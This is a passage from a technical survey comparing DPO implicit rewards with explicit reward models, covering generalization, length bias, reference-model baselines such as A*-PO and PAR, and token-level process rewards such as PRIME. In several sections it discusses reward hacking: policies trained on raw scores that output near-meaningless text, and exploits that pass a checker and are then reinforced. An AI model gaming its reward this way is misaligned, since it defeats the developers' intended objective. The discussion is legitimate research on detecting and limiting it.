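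Researchers usually compare the two by accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 50%. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the missing soft value doesn't matter. Once training is over, β doesn't matter either, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

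### A gap that appears on unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of judge from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, using three preference datasets in turn. They tested each judge on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. GPT-4 labelled one of the training datasets, UltraFeedback, and people labelled the other two, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

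Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the explicit model and the implicit reward both scored about 77% on their own dataset. On the other datasets, the explicit model scored 66.3% and the implicit reward 63.5%. The explicit model led in all nine combinations, by between 1 and 5 points. It also led when only the prompts changed (from Reddit posts to news articles) and when only the answers changed (to ones written by a different model).

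The implicit reward did better in a few exceptions. A Gemma-2B judge trained on Chatbot Arena was about a point more accurate with it on two of the five unfamiliar datasets. On RewardBench, a collection of harder tests, that judge averaged 60% with the implicit reward and 56% with the explicit one, but the explicit model won by 6 or 7 points after training on either of the other datasets. The amount of training also differed, because Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately and ended up training the explicit models for one pass through the data and the DPO models for two.

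### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained both ways on the same 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with the same learning rate and number of passes. After training, both kinds of judge ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly.

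The team tested changes of wording and changes of subject separately. To change the wording, they had GPT-4.1 either paraphrase the answers in 200 held-out pairs, using as few of the original words as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found one that had lost its meaning. To change the subject, they used two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems. With three runs per model, each test set gave 18 comparisons, and differences under 1 point counted as ties.

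| Test set | Explicit model won (%) | Tie (%) | Implicit reward won (%) | Explicit accuracy (%) | Implicit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 100 | 0 | 0 | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased | 100 | 0 | 0 | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| In French | 72 | 17 | 11 | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| In Spanish | 89 | 11 | 0 | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 22 | 0 | 78 | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 39 | 22 | 39 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
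| RewardBench code | 0 | 28 | 72 | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit model was better than the implicit reward at judging the kind of answers it had trained on, however those answers were worded. On new subjects, the implicit reward did as well or better, and on RewardBench mathematics the explicit model was close to guessing. Razin and colleagues do not explain the implicit reward's advantage there.

The gap of over 10 points on ordinary held-out pairs is harder to reconcile with the 2024 results, which showed no average gap on familiar data. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback examples, while 2,000 pairs cover far fewer ways of wording a good answer, so even ordinary held-out answers partly test performance on unfamiliar wording.

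Training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH instead gave an even larger contrast. Both judges scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench mathematics the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. Razin and colleagues classify the switch from RewardMATH to RewardBench mathematics as a change of wording because both sets contain mathematics, but the two were collected independently and probably differ in other ways too. On code, the implicit reward again scored higher, with 74.0% against 60.4%.

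*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, shows a gap in a different kind of test. Zhou and Li collected sets of four answers that differ in style, then wrote a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition but not a safety talk to teenagers. Each answer is preferred under one prompt and rejected under the other three, so a judge that ignored the prompt and always favoured long or formal answers would score exactly 50%.

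The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model chose the right answer in 62.7% of pairs, and the Tulu 3 DPO model of the same size did so in 55.4%. The DPO model's log ratios scored only about 5 points higher than a judge that ignored the prompt would. The two models share a base but may have been trained on different preferences, so they are less closely matched than those in the 2025 comparison. None of the comparisons from 2024 to 2026 went beyond 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the gap persists in much larger models.

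### Why wording matters more to the log ratio

Razin and colleagues traced the sensitivity to wording to what a single training step does to the score of an answer that is not in the data. Their theory holds the network's internal representations fixed and trains only the last layer, although their experiments trained everything. For an explicit model, let $h(y)$ be the representation of a prompt followed by answer $y$. A step on a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ changes the score of another answer $\bar y$ in proportion to

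$$\langle h(\bar y),\; h(y_w) - h(y_l) \rangle$$

The words of $\bar y$ affect this only through its representation. Language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so raising the score of "yes" should also raise the score of "certainly".

The implicit reward works differently because the last layer holds a separate vector for each token. Suppose every training answer is one token long, and training raises "yes" and lowers "no". The vectors for "certainly" and "nope" don't change, because neither token is in the data. Their probabilities for a given prompt can still change, since all the probabilities must sum to 1, but both change by the same factor. Their log ratios therefore stay equal, so the implicit reward can't rank one above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of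 unseen tokens, however long training continues. The explicit model can rank the same pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

In longer answers, a step can actively lower the score of a paraphrase. The effect of a preferred answer on an unseen one is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each answer. For token $a$ in the unseen answer and token $b$ in the preferred one, the similarity of the representations at the two positions is multiplied by

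$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a = b]$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the model's distribution over next tokens at the position of $b$, and $q$ is its distribution at the position of $a$. Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and some other token 0.1. If both tokens are "yes", then ρ is 0.42. If the unseen answer has "certainly" where the preferred one has "yes", ρ is −0.48. The two words compete for the same probability, so a step that makes one more likely can make the other less likely. The rejected answer has the opposite effect, and lowering "no" can raise the score of "nope".

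The team tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four hand-written answers expressed agreement and four expressed disagreement, and the agreeing answers were always the preferred ones in training. The explicit reward model and the implicit reward were both 100% accurate on these answers, including on new statements. On paraphrased answers, the explicit model was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward's accuracy was about 2%, averaged over four small models.

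An accuracy that far below 50% means that the implicit reward was systematically higher for disagreement. The choice of words may have contributed, because both paraphrases that expressed agreement began with "My", as did two of the four rejected answers in training. Training that makes "My" less likely as a first word would lower the score of those paraphrases whatever followed. The reward would still depend on surface wording in that case, but with other paraphrases the accuracy might have been closer to 50%.

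### Judging without being able to generate

Another explanation for the gap is that the implicit reward is harder to learn. Raising an answer's implicit reward means raising its probability, so the model seems to have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them, and for many problems finding a solution is much harder than checking one.

However, the log ratio measures the change in an answer's probability, which can be large while the probability itself remains tiny. Suppose the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion tries. A policy can give correct answers log ratios 1 higher than those of wrong answers while producing a correct answer at most 2.7 times in a billion. Its log ratios would rank every correct answer above every wrong one, but the policy would still almost never solve the problem. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, to reach a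 required margin, the probability of a correct answer need only grow by a constant factor that depends on that margin.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. The team trained Pythia-1B both ways on 1,000 networks of 10 points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the explicit model. When the team sampled one route per network from the same DPO-trained model, none was valid, even for the training networks.

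This result undermines the claim that implicit reward models rank answers poorly because they must also learn to generate them. But the task suits a reward summed over tokens, since a single step with no connection makes a route invalid, and the log ratio can fall at that step. The result also concerns only ranking, so the difficulty of generating answers could still explain why DPO sometimes trains worse policies than reinforcement learning does, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge.

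They tested two more explanations for the pattern on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The implicit reward depends on representations from the middle of an answer, where the meaning may still be incomplete, so they trained an explicit model on the average of all those representations. They also trained an implicit reward without a reference model, using the log-probability alone. Neither change removed the pattern, so the reference model in the denominator doesn't appear to be the cause.

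A third kind of judge prompts the language model to say whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. This judge was also more robust to rewording than the implicit reward, even though its score is a token probability too. That result supports the account based on wording, since the implicit reward's sensitivity seems to come from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own words.

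### Longer answers have larger log ratios

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so its size tends to grow with the length of the answer. If the log ratio averages 0.01 per token, an answer of 100 tokens scores 1 and one of 500 tokens scores 5. If the average is −0.01, the scores are −1 and −5. The sum therefore favours longer answers only when their tokens have become more likely on average.

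This may explain why Park and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), found that a DPO model's implicit reward was only weakly related to length on the preference data but strongly related to it on the policy's own samples. The average log ratio over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, which is positive and tends to grow with answer length. On the preference data, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, which works against long ones. Adding a length penalty to training made the policy's answers shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in implicit reward on its own samples.

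The bias towards longer answers matters when log ratios are used to select new training data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a DPO model's log ratios to choose preferred and rejected answers from the model's own samples. The preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so another round of training would have taught the model to write longer answers. After a correction for length, the preferred answers were on average 21 characters shorter.

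Explicit reward models can also have a length bias. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and score in 4,000 answers scored by one such model. Both explicit and implicit rewards can learn this bias from preference data, but only the implicit reward has an additional source of bias, the sum over tokens.

The usual remedies for length dependence change the sum over tokens. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) proposes sampling the same number of tokens from both answers, and *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, divides each answer's log ratio by its number of tokens. Both reduce the effect of length on the scores, but they depart from the formula that justified the log ratio as a reward. At the exact KL-penalised optimum, the summed log ratio ranks answers correctly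 whatever their length. In the toy case at β = 1, B's log ratio is 0.23 and C's is 1.23. If B were one token long and C six, C's average would be 0.21, and averaging would wrongly rank B higher. Averaging can still help in practice because trained policies are rarely at the optimum.

For reasoning problems, a bias towards long answers is especially harmful because wrong solutions are usually longer than correct ones. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) score a solution with one token's log ratio instead of a sum over all its tokens. They choose a token that the model never normally uses and train the policy so that β times this token's log ratio, measured immediately after the solution, matches a checker's verdict. The reference model gives this token a probability below about one in 480 million, so the soft value is almost zero and the scaled log ratio can match the reward itself,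 with no unknown constant.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy measures how well a judge ranks a fixed set of answers, whereas training searches for whatever answers score highest. The toy policy that fits every comparison of B and C but answers A 99% of the time would have perfect accuracy on a test set of only those comparisons. Another model trained to maximise its log ratios would learn to answer A, the worst answer.

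Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Some of the same researchers had earlier proved that policy-gradient training slows down when a judge gives a policy's answers nearly equal rewards. Razin and colleagues therefore measured the average gap between the two scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of the judge's scores. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, it was 1.01 for the explicit model and 0.81 for the implicit reward. On the new subjects, the implicit reward ranked answers more accurately but still had the smaller average gap, 0.73 against 0.81, so training against it might be slower.

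Lin and colleagues tested both judges in further training. They first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on new prompts. In each round, the model wrote eight answers per prompt, a judge scored them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. The figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

| Judge | After first DPO training (%) | After round 1 (%) | After round 2 (%) |
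|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Implicit reward | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Both judges improved the model, but the explicit one improved it almost four times as much. This agrees with the accuracy results, since the prompts were new and the policy's answers changed between rounds. But this was a single experiment on a 2-billion-parameter model, and gains had nearly stopped by the second round. Two rounds are too few to tell whether either judge would eventually have led to over-optimisation.

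## How can the reference model's own answers set the baseline?

A log ratio uses the reference model only to assign probabilities to answers. The frozen reference model can also write its own answers, which a developer can score with a reward model or a checker. These scores serve as a baseline, and the policy gets credit only for doing better. The baseline reflects how hard the prompt was before training, so a correct answer counts for more on a problem that the reference model usually fails.

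The simplest baseline of this kind is the average reward of the reference model's answers. In *PVPO*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to each question from the starting model and subtracted their average reward from the reward of every answer the policy wrote. They used five reference answers per question for tasks that needed several searches, and 16 for mathematics. They dropped questions that the reference model always got right. When it always failed, a larger model tried the question, and a correct solution from that model replaced one of the policy's attempts.

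### The soft value as a baseline

The soft value, β times the log of the reference model's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, can replace the plain average as the baseline. In the toy case the average is 0.5 and the soft value at β = 1 is 0.77. Reward minus soft value is called the optimal advantage, and at the KL-penalised optimum it equals β times the log ratio. (*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the same equality in the other direction, to read advantages off a trained model and its reference.)

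Zhang shows that the soft value equals the reference average plus β times the KL divergence from the reference model to the optimum. In the toy case, that is 0.5 + 0.27 = 0.77. The policy's average reward after the penalty equals the reference average (0.5) while the policy is still a copy of the reference model, and the soft value (0.77) when it reaches the optimum.

### Regressing the log ratio on the advantage

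The soft value is an average over the reference model's answers, so a developer can estimate it before training starts. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, built a method called A\*-PO on this fact. They first sampled eight answers per problem from the reference model and estimated the soft value as

$$\hat V^*(x) = \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(r(x,y_i)/\beta)\right)$$

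with $N = 8$. During training, the policy writes one answer per problem, and the software reduces the squared error

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \left(r(x,y) - \hat V^*(x)\right)\right)^2$$

If the estimate is exact, this error is zero for every answer at the penalised optimum. The method needs neither a value network nor a group of answers to the same problem at each step.

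The estimate is poor when good answers are rare. Suppose someone draws four reference answers in the toy case, where the true value at β = 1 is 0.77. If they are A, A, B and C, the estimate is 1.11, which is too high because C makes up a quarter of the sample instead of a tenth. If they are A, A, A and B, the estimate is 0.36, which is too low because the sample doesn't include C. About two in three samples of four answers don't include C. Averaged over all possible draws, the estimate is 0.68, a little below the true value.

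How much this matters depends on where the training answers come from. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) expands the square in a closely related loss. Apart from constants, minimising that loss means maximising the answer's log-probability times its advantage, minus β/2 times the squared log ratio. The last term is the $k_2$ penalty, which has the correct gradient when the answers are freshly sampled from the current policy. On such answers, A\*-PO follows the ordinary KL-penalised gradient on average. The estimated soft value then acts as a baseline, so an error in it adds noise without moving the optimum.

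When another model writes the answers, the same error changes what the policy learns. If the toy policy fitted the loss on the reference model's answers with the estimate of 0.36, the best fit would give A, B and C probabilities of about 0.35, 0.39 and 0.25, instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Only C, the answer the sample missed, becomes less likely. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) train in roughly this way in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. An older copy of the policy, up to about 400 gradient steps behind, writes the answers and also serves as the reference.

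### What the regression does in practice

Brantley and colleagues used β = 1/2 to estimate the soft value and β = 0.001 in the loss. The larger β makes the estimate steadier. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the estimate is 0 at either β if none of eight sampled answers is correct. If one happens to be correct, the estimate rises to 0.29 at β = 1/2 and to 0.998, almost its maximum, at β = 0.001.

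But the optimal-advantage identity needs the same β in the soft value estimate and the regression. If the reference model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the estimated soft value at β = 1/2 is about 0.48, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.52. Matching that advantage at β = 0.001 would require a log ratio between the policy and the reference model of about 520. A policy that always answered correctly, and kept the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers, would give each one a log ratio of only 1.39. The policy therefore cannot get close to the regression target, and the method as run is closer to a policy gradient with a weak KL penalty and a baseline computed in advance.

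It still worked well. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B trained on high-school competition mathematics. REBEL, another regression method, fits differences in reward between two answers.

| Method | Training time (hours) | KL divergence from reference | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 62.8 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 0.124 | 74.6 |
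| A\*-PO | 11.0 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

The hours for A\*-PO include the time spent sampling from the reference model. With the 1.5B and 3B models, A\*-PO was again the fastest, but its accuracy was about the same as that of the others, so the evidence for a saving in time is stronger than the evidence for a gain in accuracy. GRPO ran with only two answers per problem, which gives it a very rough baseline. The penalty weight for PPO and GRPO was a tenth of A\*-PO's, which may explain some of the difference in divergence.

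Brantley and colleagues varied the number of reference samples from 1 to 32 on the 3B model and found that accuracy improved up to about eight samples, then levelled off. The soft value also beat the plain average, which is what the estimate becomes when its β is infinite. Results improved as the β used in the estimate fell from infinity towards 1/8. The researchers suggest that a still smaller β would set a standard the policy can't reach.

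The reference samples can also be used to filter out problems. Removing those with no correct answer in eight tries cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy. The filter is crude, since it would remove a problem that the reference model solves 5% of the time in about two of every three cases. The theory for A\*-PO likewise covers only problems that the reference model sometimes solves. For those, A\*-PO provably gets close to the optimum with no special effort to explore.

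### Bounded rewards from comparison with reference answers

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use reference answers to limit how much a high score is worth. Their method, preference as reward (PAR), compares the score of the policy's answer with the scores of $M$ reference answers:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y^{m}_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

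Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to that reference answer, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. With many reference answers, the toy rewards become 0.39, 0.62 and 0.80, the same rewards that underlie the IPO loss, but PAR computes them with an explicit reward model.

The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal, which is where a policy copied from the reference model starts. It flattens as the policy's score rises above the reference model's. Fu and colleagues want this flattening because they found high scores less trustworthy. In their tests, the computed preference matched an outside judge's win rates up to about 0.8 and then became less reliable.

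Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO on about 33,000 prompts, then compared with the supervised model it started from. DeepSeek-V3 judged the comparison, and the win rates are adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
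| Average of five reward models' parameters | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

The raw score led to severe hacking. When asked for slides on microchips in aerospace, one policy wrote a nearly meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms. Rescaling, which uses no reference answers, came within 4 points of PAR, so much of the gain doesn't depend on the reference model. Clipping also bounds the reward but failed completely, perhaps because its limits rise with the running mean as the policy hacks. In a second pass through the data, win rates fell for rescaling and for the averaged reward model, but PAR's held up.

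Comparison with the reference does matter within PAR. PAR with a single reference answer did about as well as PAR with ten, and both did much better than applying the logistic function to the raw score. One possible reason is that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If 5 is added to every toy score, the logistic function barely separates the answers, giving 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. Subtracting a reference score removes the 5, because the reference score contains it too.

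Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mostly keeps quality high for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training. On a second dataset, training Gemma2-9B on the raw score with PPO drove the win rate to zero, while training with PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse even without PAR.

### Baselines that move with the policy

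GRPO takes its baseline from the policy's own answers. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the advantages in the toy example before that division, using the average reward of the partly trained policy (probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4) in place of a large group's average.

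| Baseline | Value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference average | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| Current policy's average | 1.10 | −1.10 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

As the policy improves, B's advantage under GRPO turns from positive to negative, even though its reward stays the same. In small groups, its advantage also varies by chance. B's reward is 0.25 above the average in the group A, A, B, C and 0.75 below the average in B, C, C, C. If all four answers are C, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

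Feng and colleagues argue that this instability wastes samples and that comparing a policy only with itself can keep it stuck in its existing behaviour. But if the average is fixed, nearly every answer beats the baseline once the policy solves most of the problems the reference model failed, and the updates then push up mediocre answers along with good ones. This is probably why Feng and colleagues update the baseline every 500 steps. A\*-PO's log ratio helps with this problem, at least when β is the same throughout, because the updates stop pushing an answer up once its log ratio matches its advantage.

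Some methods keep a frozen reference but take the baseline from the current policy. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) averages rewards over the policy's latest samples and uses the reference model only to weight each answer. The weight includes the reference probability divided by the policy's, raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, C's weight in the partly trained toy case would include a factor of 0.5, because the policy has already quadrupled C's probability.

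A reference baseline can add very little to GRPO. If the same reference average is subtracted from every reward in the group, GRPO's own subtraction cancels it out. With PAR, only the curvature of its function still has an effect. Fu and colleagues found smaller benefits with GRPO, which they attribute to GRPO having no value network for PAR to stabilise. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw score fell from about 68% to 52% during training, while PAR ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score ended with a slightly higher win rate than PAR, at 84% against 81%.

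### The scorer can still be wrong

All these methods still need a reward from outside the two models. Reference answers show what score is normal for a prompt, and comparing against them cancels an error that raises every answer's score equally, but not one that favours only the policy's new answers. For example, if C is a hack with no real value, it still has the largest advantage in every row of the table above.

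PAR shrinks the reward for such an error but usually still gives the hack the highest reward, since a higher score never earns a lower PAR reward. Suppose the string with reference probability $10^{-12}$ mistakenly scores one million and every other answer scores 0. PAR gives the string a reward of 1 and the others 0.5. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the string's odds by a factor of only 148, so it stays extremely rare. At β = 0.005, the weight in Fu and colleagues' main experiments, the factor is about $10^{43}$, and the optimal policy would produce the string almost every time. Avoiding the hack therefore still requires a penalty that is strong enough relative to the bounded reward, or training that stops before it finds the hack.

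*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. A baseline computed beforehand from a frozen model adds less of this risk, because nothing the policy writes can change it.

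## When does the log ratio measure the advantage of a single step?

The scores so far apply to whole answers. A language-model agent that changes a flight booking may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and one score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Every token has its own log ratio, so a trained model and its reference could in principle be used to score each step separately. How well such a score measures the step's advantage depends on how close the trained model is to the KL-penalised optimum and how predictable its environment is.

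### From whole answers to tokens

Treat each token as an action $a$, taken in a state $s$ made up of the prompt and all the text so far. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The version with a KL penalty on every token is the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]$$

$$V^*(s) = \max_\pi \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

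Here $s'$ is the next state, $Q^*$ is the action value (the reward for a token plus the expected value of the state it leads to), and $V^*$ is the soft value of a state. The second line is the same maximisation as for whole answers, with action values in place of rewards, so its solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$$

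Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

At the exact optimum, β times a token's log ratio is therefore its advantage over the soft value.

To see this in the toy case, suppose A is one token long, while B and C are two tokens long and share their first token. We can compute the soft values backwards from the last token, using a recursion that *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also sets out. At β = 1:

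| Token | Reference probability | Action value | Soft value before it | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.77 | −0.77 |
| First token of B and C | 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Second token of B | 0.75 | 1 | 1.36 | −0.36 |
| Second token of C | 0.25 | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

The shared first token receives no reward, but it has a log ratio of 0.59 because it leads to better answers. B's second token has a negative log ratio because C was still available at that point. The log ratios of B's two tokens sum to 0.23, which is the log ratio of the whole answer.

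That agreement holds whenever the next state is certain, as when a model only adds tokens to its own text. The expectation in the first equation then disappears, and each scaled log ratio equals the token's reward plus the change in soft value. When these ratios are summed over a whole answer, the intermediate soft values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used this argument to show that DPO also fits a score for every token, although its original derivation treats a whole answer as one action. As evidence, they put two errors, a wrong salary and a wrong position level, into a correct summary of a post about a job interview. The token log ratios of a DPO-trained model changed mainly at the two errors. They present this as qualitative evidence, and it rests on a few examples.

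The baseline here, the soft value, is the optimal policy's average action value minus the KL penalty, so the advantage averages β times the KL divergence over that policy's own choices, rather than zero. For whole answers in the toy case, this average is about 0.30. Answer B has a positive log ratio of 0.23 although its reward of 1 is below the policy's average of 1.06. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that a step was better than the agent's usual behaviour, and simply summing the scores over an agent's own steps tends to favour long runs.

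### When tools and users are unpredictable

An agent's next state often depends on a website, a database or a customer. Suppose an agent can either search for a document or give up, and the reference model is equally likely to do either. Giving up earns 0. Searching finds the document half the time, which earns 2, and otherwise earns 0. At β = 1, the action value of searching is 1 and the soft value is 0.62, so searching has a log ratio of 0.38 whether or not the agent finds the document. The reward minus the soft value is 1.38 if the search succeeds and −0.62 if it fails.

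In general, the summed log ratios of a trajectory (the full record of an agent's actions and the responses to them) equal

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0) - \sum_t \left(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_{t+1})\right]\right)$$

The last sum is luck, the amount by which each response turned out better or worse than expected. The two models alone don't determine it, so the log ratios no longer give the total reward and only partly predict whether the task succeeded. They are still a fair measure of each decision because they give the action's advantage, which depends on what the agent could expect when it acted.

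### Learning step scores from final answers

The usual way to score steps is a process reward model, a network trained on labels for each step. Those labels take a lot of work to produce. In the Math-Shepherd method, a model writes eight continuations from each step of a solution, or 80 for a ten-step solution, and each step's label depends on how many of its continuations reach the right answer.

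Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained a language model without step labels so that β times its summed log ratio predicted whether a whole solution was correct. They then used the same quantity, summed only up to a given step, as the value of the solution so far. They prove that this partial sum is β times the log of the reference model's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all possible continuations, where $r$ is the implicit reward. This follows because the trained model's probabilities sum to 1, so once the solution so far is fixed, the probability ratio of the remaining tokens averages exactly 1 under the reference model.

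This identity shows that the step scores are consistent with the implicit reward of complete solutions, including the many that nobody labelled. It doesn't show that the scores are right, because it holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises the mismatch between training, which fits only the total for a whole answer, and scoring, which uses partial sums.

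The same identity limits how high the total log ratio of correct solutions can be on average. If the reference model solves a problem 90% of the time, training can raise the combined probability of its correct solutions by a factor of at most 1.11. Their average log ratio under the reference model is then at most 0.105. At β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the logistic function converts a log ratio of 0.105 into a 50.1% chance of being correct. The scores can still rank solutions to the same problem, because the log ratios of wrong solutions can fall without limit.

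The team sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the same model on them with four different losses. They used the trained models to score solutions from three generating models, judging each solution by its worst step, and kept the best of 4, 16 or 64. Without selection, the generating models averaged 39.1% accuracy. The table also gives each trained scorer's accuracy when it solved problems itself.

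| Training loss | Accuracy after selection (%) | Accuracy when solving problems itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (log-probability as the score) | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| Noise contrastive alignment | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy on correct and incorrect labels | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |

The team's own version of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% on the same data, and the cross-entropy scorer needed about 39 times less computation to build. The gain in accuracy over Math-Shepherd is small, so the saving in computation is the stronger result. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, though those labels are noisy. The best scorer was also the worst at solving problems, which fits the earlier finding that a model can rank answers it could not have written.

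Yuan and colleagues also found that they could drop the reference model when scoring and use the trained model's log-probability alone, with no loss of accuracy. They suggest that a capable reference model already gives good steps a high probability, so dividing by that probability lowers the scores of those steps.

### Why PRIME keeps updating its reward model

Choosing among finished solutions optimises a score only weakly, but reinforcement learning optimises it much harder, so a policy can easily reward-hack a fixed step-level reward model. PRIME, the method Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, therefore retrains the reward model throughout.

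This would take too much work with step labels. Methods that estimate the labels by sampling continuations need about ten times as many samples for each step, and the team would have to repeat the sampling every time the policy changed. An implicit step-level reward model only needs to be told whether each final answer is correct, which the checker already determines for the policy's reward, so the same samples can train both models. The policy and the reward model start from the same supervised checkpoint, so developers don't need a separate reward-modelling stage or data for one.

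The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the rewards combine. The policy writes several answers to each problem. The advantage at each token adds the step rewards that follow it to the checker's reward for the whole answer, with a baseline taken from the other answers in the group. The survey also notes that, in general, summing future step rewards lets small errors accumulate and allows a policy to exploit steps with undeservedly high scores.

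Cui and colleagues report that reinforcement learning starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base gave an average improvement of 15.1% over the supervised model on several reasoning benchmarks. That figure is for the whole of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the step rewards contributed. Updating the reward model corrects only the errors the checker can catch. If an exploit passes the checker, it is labelled "correct", and retraining teaches the reward model to score its steps highly.

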